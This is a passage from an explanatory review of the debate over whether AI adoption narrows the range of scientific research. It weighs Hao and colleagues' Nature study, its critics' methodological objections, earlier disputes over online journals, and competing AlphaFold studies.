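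This adds a danger that the feedback loop leaves out. Suppose a team builds an AI tool to estimate something nobody can observe directly, such as a person's political ideology. Designing it takes dozens or even hundreds of small judgements about what to count and what to train on. Teams that lack the resources to build their own adopt the tool and never see those judgements. If one judgement was wrong, every study that uses the tool has the same error, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

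Messeri and Crockett also suggest why scientists might not notice the narrowing. They describe an "illusion of exploratory breadth," in which researchers mistake the hypotheses they can test with AI for all the hypotheses there are. With so many new findings coming in, a field may seem to be exploring widely when its range has shrunk. They do not expect better models to solve this, since people may trust a more capable tool more readily. They don't oppose all use of AI in research, and they regard its use for routine tasks as low in risk.

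Their article is an argument about what could happen, based largely on evidence from psychology experiments and earlier technologies. Hao and colleagues have since measured one part of it, the spread of topics, but embeddings are a poor guide to whether methods are becoming more alike, and they don't measure who does the research. Evans shares the concern about methods, and discussed the risk of methodological monocultures in his article "After Science", which a University of Chicago release connects with the study.

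Messeri told Zhao that the study should set off "loud alarm bells" and called for a reckoning over "a tool that benefits individuals but destroys science". "Destroys" goes far beyond the finding that a small minority of papers cover about 5% less ground. Her remark makes more sense as a prediction, but she would need evidence that the narrowing will grow as AI spreads.

### Chatbots and the genres of research

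The political scientist Henry Farrell, who has written with Evans, tried to extend the argument to large language models in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. He starts with scientific publishing, where discovery is slow and unpredictable but careers depend on a steady supply of papers. When someone finds a type of paper that gets past reviewers, others copy its methods, structure and way of arguing, and over time it becomes a genre.

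Farrell's example from his own field is the survey experiment, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups of people different versions of a question and compare the answers. Political science journals want evidence of cause and effect, which is hard to get from real politics. Survey experiments provide it because the researcher controls who sees which version. Farrell thinks some of these studies are good, but many have done more for researchers' careers than for our understanding of politics. He admits that colleagues may reasonably disagree.

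Farrell argues that LLMs are very good at learning and reproducing the features of a genre. He compares them to the Yugoslav folk singers in Albert Lord's book *The Singer of Tales*, who could produce endless variations on traditional stories by combining stock phrases and plots. That week, Andy Hall of Stanford had suggested that one academic could write thousands of empirical papers a year with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The next day, Hall published Claude Code's replication of one of his earlier papers. Farrell expects tools like this to flood fields with papers that address already popular questions in already popular ways.

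Farrell also wrote in January 2026 that LLMs were remarkably poor at producing useful novelty. This is no longer true of the strongest models, but his argument does not depend on that claim. A model capable of original work will still write formulaic papers if users ask for them, and users will ask as long as journals accept them.

Farrell acknowledges that the Nature study gives his argument little direct support, because Hao and colleagues did not set out to detect LLM use. They would normally count a paper that was designed and written with a chatbot's help as a non-AI paper. Farrell's argument is therefore a prediction that newer AI will worsen a pattern the team found with older AI. In the comments, Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind replied that AI could equally free scientists to explore harder ideas. Farrell answered that he was criticising the dominant ways of using LLMs under present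 incentives, and that other uses could have very different effects.

### The earlier dispute over online journals

Evans had reached a similar conclusion about online journals 18 years earlier. In the 1990s and 2000s, journals moved online and scientists gained access to far more papers than any one library could hold. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), Evans reported that as more issues came online, scientists cited newer papers and fewer different ones. Most people had expected them to read and cite more widely. He used a database of 34 million articles, with citations from 1945 to 2005 and records of which journals were online between 1998 and 2005. Writing in The Scholarly Kitchen (2008), a blog about academic publishing, Phil Davis put the effect at 14% fewer distinct articles cited for each year of a journal's online availability.

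Evans's explanation was that print had forced people to browse. Scientists leafing through a bound volume came across articles they weren't looking for. Online, they followed links and read the top search results, which tended to be popular articles, and this made those articles more popular still. The trend toward sampling less as more became available was strongest in the life sciences and weaker in business and law, according to *Electronic Research Publications* (2008), a press release from his university.

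As in the AI study, a tool that saves each scientist time also directs everyone to the same places. But other researchers soon challenged the earlier result. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (Larivière, Gingras and Archambault, 2008; journal publication 2009) examined citations to more than 27 million papers and found that citations were becoming less concentrated.

They used three measures. The share of papers with at least one citation had risen since the 1970s everywhere except in the humanities. Citations were also less dominated by a few papers. In 1990 the top 24% of medical papers received 80% of the citations, and by 2005 it took the top 33% to reach the same total. In the natural sciences and engineering the figure rose from 23% to 28%. The third measure was the one Evans had used, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to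 judge whether a few firms dominate a market. If s[i] is paper i's share of all citations, then

HHI = s[1]² + s[2]² + … + s[n]²

A higher Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) means citations are more concentrated. The index had also fallen, but this is the weakest of the three results. If n papers share the citations equally, the HHI is 1/n, so it falls whenever more papers receive citations, even if scientists' habits stay the same. Larivière and colleagues themselves attribute the drop to the growing number of papers.

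*Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* (Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière, 2023) made the reason for the disagreement clearer 15 years later. It showed that the answer can depend on whether researchers count papers that nobody cites. For example, if four papers have 10, 10, 0 and 0 citations, the Gini coefficient is 0.5 for all four, but 0 for the two cited papers, because they have the same number of citations. If each uncited paper then receives one citation, the coefficient for all four falls to 0.41, so citations have become more equal. But a researcher who leaves out uncited papers sees a rise from 0 to 0.41, because two weakly cited papers have entered the calculation.

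Much the same thing happened in the real data. The share of papers with no citations after ten years fell from 34% for those published in 1980 to 11% for those from 2010. When Kozlowski and colleagues included uncited papers, concentration fell by 5% to 8% from 1980 to 2020. When they worked from reference lists, as Evans had done, and left out uncited papers, it rose by 4% to 7%. They conclude that citations are increasingly scattered. Most of the decline in concentration occurred between 1990 and the late 2000s, which includes the years when journals were moving online.

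Evans could still be right about online access. Larivière and colleagues conceded that they had not tested it, though they thought his effect must be either marginal or an artefact. Online access could have pushed scientists towards the same papers while the growth of science in Asia and Europe spread citations out by more. Similarly, even if AI draws its users towards the same topics, science as a whole can become more varied over the same period, and comparing AI papers with other papers cannot show whether it has.

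### What crowding is good for

Hao and colleagues grant that concentration can help scientists replicate results and reach practical solutions sooner. The worked example is consistent with this, since the first four labs on the data-rich problem each add more than a lab on the neglected one. AlphaFold is a good real example, because it came from a problem that a great many people had worked on. Even Salzberg, who thinks scientists now look for problems to suit their AI tools, told Riddle that AlphaFold was "a real breakthrough".

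Others have gone further in defence of crowding. Davis suggested in The Scholarly Kitchen that Evans's 2008 result might be good news, because science is supposed to reach agreement and close debates, and if researchers ignore more of the literature, perhaps much of it deserves to be ignored. Farrell, despite his worries, accepts that scientists need some shared genres to coordinate, and that Hall's experiment automated replication, which is valuable but brings little prestige. One of his readers, a retired scientist, pointed out that when mediocre papers accumulate in one genre, somebody often analyses them together and finds something new. Evans himself told Carroll that a science of constant disruption would have "no memory and no accumulation".

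The value of replication depends on how independent the replications are. In *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, Duede and Evans (2024) argue that scientists who work on similar problems and share data and methods understand and trust one another's research more. But their agreement then adds less to what science can be sure of, because they are likely to share the same mistakes. On this account, agreement within the "lonely crowds" of AI research could be strong or weak evidence. Teams that reach the same answer without knowing of each other provide better evidence than teams that copy each other, as long as they used different data and methods. If they all trained similar models on the same public dataset, they have repeated much the same study.

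## The view that the study does not show science narrowing

Critics of the study mostly accept its figures and dispute what the figures mean. On their reading, Hao and colleagues found that papers recognisable as AI papers resemble one another a little more than other papers do. That is a much smaller claim than that AI is narrowing science. The critics have written short comments rather than full reanalyses, so anyone who wants to test their objections has to work from the paper's own definitions, tables and supplement. (*Nature* also makes the referees' reports available.)

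### Papers that share a vocabulary

Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind made the most direct criticism of the method, in the comments on Farrell's post in Programmable Mutter. The classifier selects papers that share technical terms such as "neural network", and the embedding model, which also works from a paper's text, tends to place papers with shared terms close together. Griffin argued that the AI papers would therefore look narrow "by definition".

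The abstracts of a paper on heart disease and a paper on earthquakes have more in common if both describe training a neural network than if one reports a drug trial and the other a field survey.

Griffin did not estimate the size of this effect, but a rough calculation suggests that it need not be large. Suppose a paper's distance from the centre has one part for subject and one for method, at right angles to each other:

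distance² = subject² + method²

If the farthest non-AI paper is 95.4 units away by subject and 30 by method, its total distance is 100. An AI paper equally far away by subject, but with no difference in method, is 95.4 units away. The gap is 4.6%, even though the range of subjects is the same. Real embeddings don't separate subject from method this neatly, so the example shows only that a modest effect of vocabulary could produce a gap of this size.

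An example in the supplement illustrates how much the classifier depends on words. Hao and colleagues describe a 2006 geology paper that it wrongly flagged, largely because of the words "representing" and "deep", though the paper used "deep" to describe uncertainty. They consider such mistakes rare.

In the study's defence, the embedding model learned from citation links as well as words, so it should place papers partly by the literature they belong to. But the team's other checks on distance do not address Griffin's point, because the shared vocabulary remains after compressing the embeddings, changing the measure of distance or switching to Web of Science papers. It also remains in the comparison within tiers of data abundance. AI papers covered less ground in every tier, as one would expect if their shared vocabulary were drawing them together.

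The lower follow-on engagement doesn't depend on embeddings, and neither does the finding that AI papers have lower disruption scores than other papers despite their extra citations. Hao and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that AI papers mostly develop existing fields. Both results support the broader worry about AI research, but neither measures how many subjects it covers.

The team compared AI's citation advantage with that of nanotechnology, using papers with "nano" in the title, and found that nanotechnology's advantage eventually faded while AI's did not. The same comparison for breadth would help show whether any group of papers that share a method covers a narrower range of topics. If nanotechnology papers were also about 5% narrower, the study's result would be weak evidence of an effect particular to AI.

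There is also a puzzle about how well the classifier works. The team describes the 1,320 papers it gave to human labellers as a random sample, but the published scores show that it must have contained far more AI papers than the collection does. On one set of 60 medical papers the classifier's F1-score was 0.978. The score can be written as

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + mistakes)

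A score of 0.978 requires 22 correct flags if there was one mistake (44/45), and more if there were more mistakes. So at least 22 of the 60 papers were AI papers, whereas a random sample would be expected to contain fewer than one at a rate of 0.75%.

A score from an enriched sample may not hold for the whole collection. Suppose half of the 1,320 papers came from those the classifier had flagged and half from the rest. Each of the 660 unflagged papers would then represent about 62,000 others. If one of them used AI, the classifier would have missed roughly 62,000 AI papers, a fifth of the number it found. The missed papers would probably be the ones that sound least like AI research, so leaving them out would make the AI group look more uniform than it is. The team may have drawn its sample in some other way, but the 0.875 score does not rule this out.

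### Topics that suit AI, and AI that leaves no trace

Griffin's second objection was that AI is suitable only for some areas of research, which may cover a narrower range to begin with. Hao and colleagues partly agree, since they attribute the narrowing to data-rich topics, but they differ from Griffin over whether AI has drawn scientists away from other work. The comparison within tiers answers part of his objection by showing that the concentration of AI papers in data-rich topics doesn't fully explain the gap. But topics with equally plentiful data can differ in how well AI suits them. Images of skin lesions and free-text hospital notes are both abundant, for example, but AI was much better with the images for most of the period.

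He also pointed out that the study misses scientists who use AI's predictions without mentioning them in the abstract. A biologist who looks up a protein's shape in AlphaFold's database and then studies that protein in the laboratory would usually count as a non-AI author. If the prediction led her to a protein nobody had studied, she would widen the range of the non-AI papers. Her work would make AI papers look narrower by comparison, even though AI had helped her. Griffin cited a study of AlphaFold's users that found this kind of widening, and disclosed that his colleagues had helped pay for that study.

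He read the result on paper families in the same way. If the papers citing AI work range more widely than those citing other work, AI may be supplying tools that many kinds of scientist can use. The team compared families with equal numbers of citing papers, so the wider range isn't just a result of AI papers having more citations. But a popular tool can have users in many fields and still lead them all to similar questions, so the finding fits both views.

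Griffin works for a company that makes AI tools for scientists, so he has an interest in the outcome of this debate. But Evans has a declared affiliation with Google, which owns DeepMind, so the two men's ties don't help much in judging who is right.

### What counts as AI

Another reader of Farrell's post thought the study's definition of AI was too broad to be useful. The most common methods it counts as AI include two decades-old statistical techniques: principal component analysis, which condenses many related measurements into a few, and logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The reader asked why, if these count as AI, linear regression or all of statistics should not count too.

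Linear regression does appear in the team's tables. It is the eighth most common method in AI-augmented geology papers from 2025, and a version with several variables ranked fourth in chemistry in the 1990s. Logistic regression ranked first in chemistry in the 1980s, and principal component analysis was still second in 2025.

However, the tables make the definition look looser than it was. Hao and colleagues counted these terms in the abstracts of papers that the classifier had already flagged, and did not use them to flag papers. Medical researchers often use logistic regression, and if every paper that used it had counted as AI, the AI share of medicine would surely be much higher. Some of the flagged papers may mention regression only as the older method that a neural network outperformed.

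All twelve human labellers had a background in electrical engineering or computer science, though one had also studied physics and another biology. Their near-perfect agreement therefore shows only that people with similar training agree on what counts as AI. A chemist who has used principal component analysis for thirty years might disagree.

The results for recent papers are a better reply. After 2022, principal component analysis is no longer among the ten most common methods overall, and neural networks for images rank first. AI papers from this period still cover less ground, so old statistical techniques can't fully explain the gap. *When AI Meets Science* (2026), a separate study with its own definition of AI, also found AI-based research more concentrated in a few topics. That research relied more on the family of models that includes linear and logistic regression, so the blurred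 boundary between AI and statistics is not unique to Hao and colleagues.

The reader's complaint is strongest against applying the study to chatbots, because an average over tools from 1980s regression to LLMs may not describe any one of them.

### A gap between two groups is not a decline

Even if AI papers cover less ground than other papers, science as a whole may not have narrowed. For example, if all subjects lay along a line, non-AI papers might span −10 to 10 and AI papers −9 to 9. Both groups would be centred on 0, so their extents would be 10 and 9, and the AI extent would be 10% smaller. Together, the papers would still cover everything from −10 to 10.

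Scientists between −9 and 9 may have taken up AI because it suited their problems, while those at the edges carried on as before, in which case nothing has been lost. The two extents would be the same if scientists had instead abandoned the edges to use AI nearer the middle, which would be a loss, as long as a few non-AI papers remained at −10 and 10.

The gap between the groups can even shrink as science narrows. If *every* scientist left the edges, non-AI papers would also span only −9 to 9, and the gap would be zero although science had narrowed by 10%.

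Defenders of the study can reply that research time is limited. A lab that spends three years on an AI project can't spend them on something else, and the share of papers that use AI has risen steeply. If AI papers kept replacing other papers and stayed narrower, science as a whole would eventually narrow. This is a reasonable prediction, but testing it would require tracking what the same scientists worked on before and after they took up AI. The team did follow matched scientists over time, but it compared their output and citations, not their subjects.

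Some commentators mentioned the problem but did not pursue it. An economics blog post, *Evidence that artificial intelligence is increasing the impact, but narrowing the scope* (2026), acknowledges that AI may attract different researchers and different types of research, but still describes AI in science as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. That description holds only if AI use causes a loss of breadth, which is the point in doubt. A short Marginal Revolution blog post, *Claims about AI and science* (2026), advises readers to treat the numbers as "quite context-specific" and adds that the narrowing is not necessarily bad.

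Another weakness of the comparison is that AI papers are concentrated in recent years, while non-AI papers are spread more evenly over the 45 years. Research topics change over time, so a sample that reaches back to the 1980s should span a wider range of them than one drawn mostly from the 2010s and 2020s, whatever methods the papers use. The team doesn't report matching the samples by year in the methods section. It still found a gap in a separate analysis of papers from 2023 onwards, which largely avoids the problem, so timing cannot explain all of the gap, but it could have made the 4.63% figure too large.

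### What a radius can show

In the abstract, Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption shrinks the "collective volume of scientific topics studied" by 4.63%. But the figure is a reduction in distance, and how much space that represents depends on the number of dimensions. If the radius falls to 0.9537 of its former length, then in d dimensions the volume falls to 0.9537^d:

| Dimensions | Loss of volume |
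|---|---|
| 1 (a line) | 4.6% |
| 2 (a circle) | 9.0% |
| 3 (a ball) | 13.3% |
| 135 (the compressed embeddings) | 99.8% |

Papers fill only a tiny part of the space, so most of the volume lost in the last row would have been empty, and the row does not show that AI research has lost 99.8% of its topics. The radius can also shrink without any loss of topics, since ten topics can all move a little closer to the centre.

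The measure also depends entirely on the farthest paper. Suppose 999 papers lie within 10 units of the centre and one lies 13 units out. Removing that one paper would reduce the extent from 13 to at most 10, a drop of at least 23%, even though the other 999 papers were the same.

Taking the median of many samples keeps any one freak paper from deciding the result, but each sample's extent is still the distance to its most remote paper. If F is the share of all papers within some distance of the centre, the chance that a whole sample of 1,000 falls within that distance is F^1000. The median extent is roughly the distance at which this chance is one half:

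F = 0.5^(1/1000) = 0.9993

About 99.93% of papers lie closer to the center than the median extent. The headline figure therefore compares the most remote one in about 1,400 papers in each group. In a discipline with 20,000 AI papers, around 14 would lie beyond the median extent.

Papers that far out may have a garbled abstract or belong to another discipline, since OpenAlex assigns topics automatically, rather than being adventurous research. Letters, editorials and corrections could also be among them. The team removed reviews and other special items, which made up 9.26% of the papers, when it checked its citation results, but it does not report doing the same for breadth. Misplaced papers and items that aren't research are probably rarer among the AI papers, because the classifier picked those for reading like technical research.

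Other researchers have chosen measures less sensitive to outliers. *Embedding or bridging?* (2026) uses the 90th percentile of the distances between a paper's references, and *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) uses the average distance between all pairs of papers.

Hao and colleagues' best answer to the concern about outliers is knowledge entropy, which was also lower for AI papers and doesn't depend on the single farthest paper. The Web of Science check also helps, because a more selective database should contain fewer stray items. Together, these results make it unlikely that outliers alone explain the gap. But the team recalculated entropy when it compressed the embeddings, which suggests that entropy is also calculated from the embeddings and is open to Griffin's objection about vocabulary.

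The results for subfields are harder to judge. If the direction were a matter of chance, AI papers would have the smaller extent in about half of the 200 or more subfields, and the 70% that the team found would be extraordinarily unlikely, although neighbouring subfields share papers and habits, so they are not really 200 separate tests. However, the 310,957 AI papers average only about 1,200 per subfield across about 250 subfields, and because AI research is concentrated, many subfields must have fewer than 1,000. The methods section describes only samples of 1,000 papers. If the team filled up small groups by drawing the same AI papers repeatedly, those samples would contain fewer different papers and would look narrower for that reason alone. Equal, smaller samples for both groups would avoid this.

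### Who counts as an AI user

The career results have a different weakness. A scientist counts as an AI user after publishing a single AI-augmented paper, so people who publish a lot have more chances to qualify. If each paper has probability p of being an AI paper, the chance that someone with n papers has at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.75%, the average for the collection, a scientist with five papers has about a 4% chance of being counted as an AI user, and one with 50 papers has about a 31% chance. Suppose that half of all scientists write five papers, half write 50, and AI has no effect on anyone's output. The AI users would still average about 45 papers and the others about 24, so AI would appear to nearly double a scientist's output.

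Scientists can count as AI users in the study without having used AI themselves. A laboratory head whose name appears on 50 papers, for example, counts as one if a single student trains a neural network.

The economists Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) published the same formula in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, a criticism of a related study in *Science*. That study found that researchers post more preprints after they start using LLMs, and it dated each researcher's adoption from the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts. The economists simulated 100,000 researchers whose output AI did not affect. Dating adoption by first detection produced a false rise in output that was significant on a standard test in 99.8% of cases, compared with 4.9% when the dates were chosen at random. When they searched real abstracts for the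 words "data", "paper" or "find" instead of using the detector, they got almost the same rise as with the detector.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that the bias is real but argue that it is too small to explain their result. When they flagged papers at random but at the same rate as the detector, the real detector still showed a larger rise, by about 13% to 20%. They also identified LLM users from papers posted in 2023 and found that those people's output was 17% to 25% higher in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. The same test on data from before ChatGPT showed no increase. They do not claim that LLMs caused the rise. They also cite the *Nature* paper as another example of the general approach of comparing people who adopt AI with people who don't.

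The exchange helps readers judge which of the *Nature* results to trust. The raw ratios of 3.02 for papers and 4.84 for citations are highly vulnerable to the problem. The ratio of 2.41 among people who had published every year for ten years is also highly vulnerable, because the most prolific of them still have the best chance of qualifying.

The comparison of scientists with similar early records holds up better. Its control group consists of people who never published an AI paper, which tends to exclude those who became more productive later. In the simplest version of Renault and colleagues' model, in which everyone has the same underlying rate of output, this exclusion multiplies the control group's average output by 1 − p, where p is the share of AI papers in a scientist's field. If that share is 0.75%, AI users would seem to publish about 0.8% more than the control group, but Evans's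 team found a difference of 9.61%. The share would have to be about 9% for this effect alone to produce the whole difference. The team also repeated the comparison with 9,837 scientists who took up AI in their fifth year and found the same pattern.

Other differences could account for the matched results. The team describes matching people on early citations or early output, but not on field, institution or the year they started. A well-funded laboratory might give a young scientist both the computers to use AI and the help to publish more. The breakdown of who leaves research is consistent with this explanation. AI users were less likely to leave in North America and the Asia-Pacific region, but Hao and colleagues found the benefit "far less pronounced" in Africa and South America. It was also smaller for women than for men. This could mean that AI helps only people who have the means to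 use it well, or that the benefit came from those means rather than from AI.

The finding that junior AI users are more likely to become project leaders has the most serious problem. According to the methods section, the team sorted scientists by whether they had published AI-augmented papers, with no stated requirement that the papers come before the promotion. A scientist who stays, runs a laboratory and publishes 50 papers has many more chances to become an AI user than one who leaves after five, and some of those chances come long after becoming a leader. Success would then be as much a cause of AI use as a result of it. Counting only AI papers from the first few years of each career, and comparing people who were still publishing at that point, would remove most of this bias.

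## The view that AI can widen research

Some of the study's critics dispute its measurements and also argue that AI can lead scientists to study questions they would otherwise have left alone, and that it has already done so in protein research.

### How AI could open neglected areas

Griffin set out much of this argument in his reply to Farrell. If AI makes scientists more productive, it could give them time for newer and harder ideas. If it makes other disciplines easier to enter, scientists could combine ideas from several fields, which is a common source of original work. He also expects scientists to use AI to design better and more novel experiments, so they learn more from each costly experiment. And he thinks developers could train models to come up with unusual problems as well as to answer questions accurately.

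These are possibilities, and each depends on what scientists choose to do. A scientist can use a free day to work on a hard question or on another safe paper, and universities still reward the safe paper more if they judge scientists by how many papers they publish. Griffin accepts this. He thinks the free time would help most if the pressure to publish eased, but he doesn't assume it will.

George Richardson of the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group, points out in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?* (2026) that confirming a protein's structure in the laboratory is slow and expensive, so scientists prefer proteins that are fairly sure to give a result. A good prediction makes an unfamiliar protein less risky to study. He suggests that AI could do the same for materials, for example by screening millions of candidate superconductors and picking out unconventional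 ones to test.

Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University who studies science, wants larger and better datasets in fields that have made little use of AI. He told Zhao that "a brighter future involves making data more abundant across more domains". This remedy fits the cause that Hao and colleagues proposed, but more data may not be enough. In their study, AI papers covered a narrower range even among topics with similar amounts of data. And in the streetlight experiment, revealing one middling option made groups explore less. A new dataset on one part of a field could have the same effect, whereas data on the whole field would not single out one area for researchers to gather around.

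Yong Li, a co-author of the *Nature* study, told Zhao that AI should develop from analysing data into autonomous agents capable of scientific creativity, which could widen science again. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist quoted in an essay by Google DeepMind, expects scientists to start the day by reviewing experiments and analyses that their agents ran overnight. Such agents would widen research only if their ideas differed from one another and from what people would have tried anyway.

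### The AlphaFold study

Griffin's main evidence is a study of AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021. In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) examined whether scientists who built on AlphaFold solved more protein structures than others, and whether those structures were more unusual.

Google DeepMind supported the study financially. Innovation Growth Lab, where both authors work, describes the project as a commission, while Google DeepMind (2025) called it an "independent analysis". The lab controlled the methods, analysis and report, and Google DeepMind ran none of the analysis.

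Ampudia Vicente and Richardson had no direct record of who used AlphaFold, so they traced papers that cited one of three core AlphaFold papers, directly or through a chain of other papers. To measure results, they counted structures that scientists had determined by experiment, not just predicted, and deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive.

They compared AlphaFold's users with structural biologists in general and with scientists who built on other highly cited advances of the same period, including other AI tools, methods of predicting protein structure without AI, and new laboratory techniques. The second comparison helps account for selection effects, because if ambitious scientists tend to take up whatever is new, the users of those other advances should show similar gains.

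The team matched scientists on field, location and earlier publications and citations, then used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (users after − users before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose AlphaFold users went from 4 structures a year to 7, while similar scientists who didn't use it went from 4 to 5. Users would probably have gained one structure a year without AlphaFold, so its estimated effect would be 3 − 1 = 2 structures a year.

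Ampudia Vicente and Richardson report that individual scientists who built on AlphaFold deposited 45% more structures than the baseline group, and 49% more structures of previously unsolved proteins. For whole laboratories, the figures were 27% and 44%. Most of the other new methods had weak or no links with these measures.

The team also measured how unusual the structures were by comparing each with the most similar one already in the archive. On average, structures in AlphaFold-linked papers scored 4% lower on similarity than those in the baseline group. For laboratories, the difference was 1.7%. So the users solved many more new proteins, but their shapes were only slightly more novel. The new structures also tended to be less precise, perhaps because unfamiliar proteins are harder to work with.

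Griffin described this approach as more causal than the *Nature* study's, which is fair, since it follows the same scientists before and after they took up a tool. But the authors say they cannot establish strict causation. Even after matching, the laboratories that took up AlphaFold had a stronger record of depositing structures than the others. Also, a scientist who has already decided to study an unfamiliar protein has more reason to look up AlphaFold's prediction and cite it. In that case, the choice of protein would explain the use of AlphaFold.

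### What other researchers found

Three academic teams published studies of AlphaFold in 2026, and they disagree about whether it widened protein research.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied papers about roughly 570,000 proteins, only 8% of which had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. AlphaFold's predictions added little for that 8% but provided a lot of new information about the rest. According to *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, research on the previously unsolved proteins grew by 16% to 25% relative to research on the solved ones, and by more than 35% by 2024. Hill and Stein call this a "floodlight" effect. They found no similar shift in early drug development.

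Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, studied 245,396 experimental protein structures. Before AlphaFold, the share of structures that came from unfamiliar groups of proteins was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After its release the share levelled off, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than if the earlier decline had continued. The change was concentrated among proteins that AlphaFold predicts with confidence and among papers that cite it. On these figures, AlphaFold stopped the decline but did not start an expansion. Sun, Choi and Yin can't rule out that laboratories reopening after the COVID-19 pandemic played a part.

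*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against widening. For about 530,000 proteins, Mohnen and Gans measured how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with confidence, then checked whether well-predicted proteins attracted more laboratory work after 2021. Compared with no confident prediction, a confident prediction of the whole protein was associated with 41% more structures overall and 64% more additional structures of proteins that scientists had already studied. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. The first structures that did appear tended to be of close relatives of solved proteins, and structures with new shapes became less common.

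Mohnen and Gans explain the difference by two effects of a prediction. It makes experiments easier because scientists have a model to start from, but it also makes the first experiment on a protein less informative because the prediction already gives the basic shape. Scientists therefore often use the easier experiments to study something AlphaFold did not supply, such as how a known protein changes shape or binds to a drug. This work is valuable, but it deepens knowledge of familiar proteins.

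The teams disagree partly because they counted different things. A biologist can use a predicted structure to study a protein whose structure nobody has solved in the laboratory, so papers on unsolved proteins can increase, as Hill and Stein found, without an increase in first structures. Sun and colleagues also looked at papers that use structural knowledge. By 2025, the share of these papers on genes without an experimental structure was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend. Both teams, using different data, therefore found that biologists now study a wider range of proteins.

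The results on laboratory structures are harder to reconcile. Sun and colleagues found that the decline in novelty stopped among proteins with confident predictions, the same group in which Mohnen and Gans found no rise in first structures. Sun and colleagues tracked novelty as a share over time, while Mohnen and Gans compared proteins with each other. The decline before 2021 complicates both analyses. Mohnen and Gans estimate that first structures fell by 31% for fully predicted proteins, but they treat the figure with caution because their checks show that part of the fall began before AlphaFold.

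### How one tool can widen a field and still draw a crowd

Sun and colleagues argue that a tool's effect depends on where it helps most. Let z be a project's distance from existing knowledge and h(z) its chance of success. The tool's contribution is then

r(z) = h(z) with the tool / h(z) without it

If r rises with z, the tool helps most with unfamiliar problems, and Sun and colleagues call it "frontier-expanding". If r falls with z, they call it "data-reinforcing". In an invented example, a familiar protein is worth 1 if the project succeeds, an unfamiliar one is worth 5, and both cost the same to study:

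| | Familiar protein | Unfamiliar protein |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 50% × 1 = 0.50 | 5% × 5 = 0.25 |
| Frontier-expanding tool | 60% × 1 = 0.60 | 15% × 5 = 0.75 |
| Data-reinforcing tool | 90% × 1 = 0.90 | 6% × 5 = 0.30 |

Both tools raise the chance of success with both proteins, but only the frontier-expanding one gives a scientist a reason to switch to the unfamiliar protein. Sun and colleagues classify AlphaFold as frontier-expanding. Mohnen and Gans's results suggest that AlphaFold can be frontier-expanding for biologists who use structures and closer to data-reinforcing for those who solve them.

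A tool that expands the frontier of one field can still concentrate science as a whole. Suppose 20 of 100 laboratories work on proteins and cover ten protein families. A new tool draws in 20 more laboratories, and the 40 together cover 25 families. Protein research is now much broader, but the number of laboratories working on everything else has fallen from 80 to 60. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson could not have detected this shift, because they drew their comparison groups from structural biology. They say they cannot rule out that scientists are concentrating on problems that suit AI.

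James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, says more than 3.3 million scientists have used AlphaFold's predicted structures (Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*). But this figure doesn't show which subjects those scientists would otherwise have studied.

Crowding can also worsen over time, because developers train new AI systems on the structures that scientists deposit today. A laboratory that solves a protein unlike the known ones improves the next system for everyone but gets little reward. This is the public goods problem Evans describes, and it arises here in a field where AI has had some of its greatest success. Mohnen and Gans warn that if most laboratories stay near known proteins, later systems will have little data about the rest.

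### What scientists say they do with AI

AlphaFold does one well-defined job. Most of the evidence on how scientists work with general tools, such as chatbots, comes from the companies that make them.

In September 2026, *AI in Science*, by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, combined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of over 600 scientists. Most of the team worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and they thank Griffin for his help or support. The interactions came from users of all kinds over two weeks in April, according to Axios' *Google* (2026), and the team had to filter out those that were not scientific work.

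Nearly half of the scientists surveyed used AI every day. They reported saving just under seven hours a week, putting most of that time back into research, and gaining more insights from other fields. These answers fit Griffin's hopes that AI would free up time and make other disciplines easier to access.

Other answers fit this view less well. Scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent checking AI's output, and a tilt towards safer questions. The tilt counts against the idea that scientists will use the time they save to take more risks. The backlog matters because laboratory work is still slow. If a laboratory uses AI to help think of 20 hypotheses a month but can test only two, the breadth of its research depends on which two it picks, however varied the list is.

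OpenAI (2026) reported that weekly ChatGPT messages on advanced science and mathematics rose from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million during 2025. These figures don't show whether users were working on different problems or the same ones.

The same difficulty affects Google's finding on insights from other fields. If ten chemists ask the same model for an idea from biology and all get the same answer, each will feel that their work has become broader, even though all ten are working on the same thing. A survey of individuals can't distinguish this from real widening. It also can't show what the scientists would have done without AI.

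One advantage of company records over publications is that they include questions that scientists asked and then dropped, and uses of AI that never appear in an abstract. Hao and colleagues could not see either. But counts of hours saved or messages sent don't measure diversity. To do that, researchers would have to compare the questions of many scientists with one another and with those of similar scientists who use AI less.

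### Evans's answer

Evans told Zhao that he does not think AI has to narrow research. He wants AI to help create new fields "rather than just turning the thumbscrews on old questions".

This puts him closer to the optimists than a reader of the headlines would think. His team's proposal to use AI to gather new kinds of data is close to what Lin wants and fits Griffin's hope for better experiments. Griffin accepts that language models could make matters worse if scientists are rewarded only for publishing and nobody has time to review the results. Richardson, whose study is Griffin's main evidence of widening, calls the risk of AI monocultures "real".

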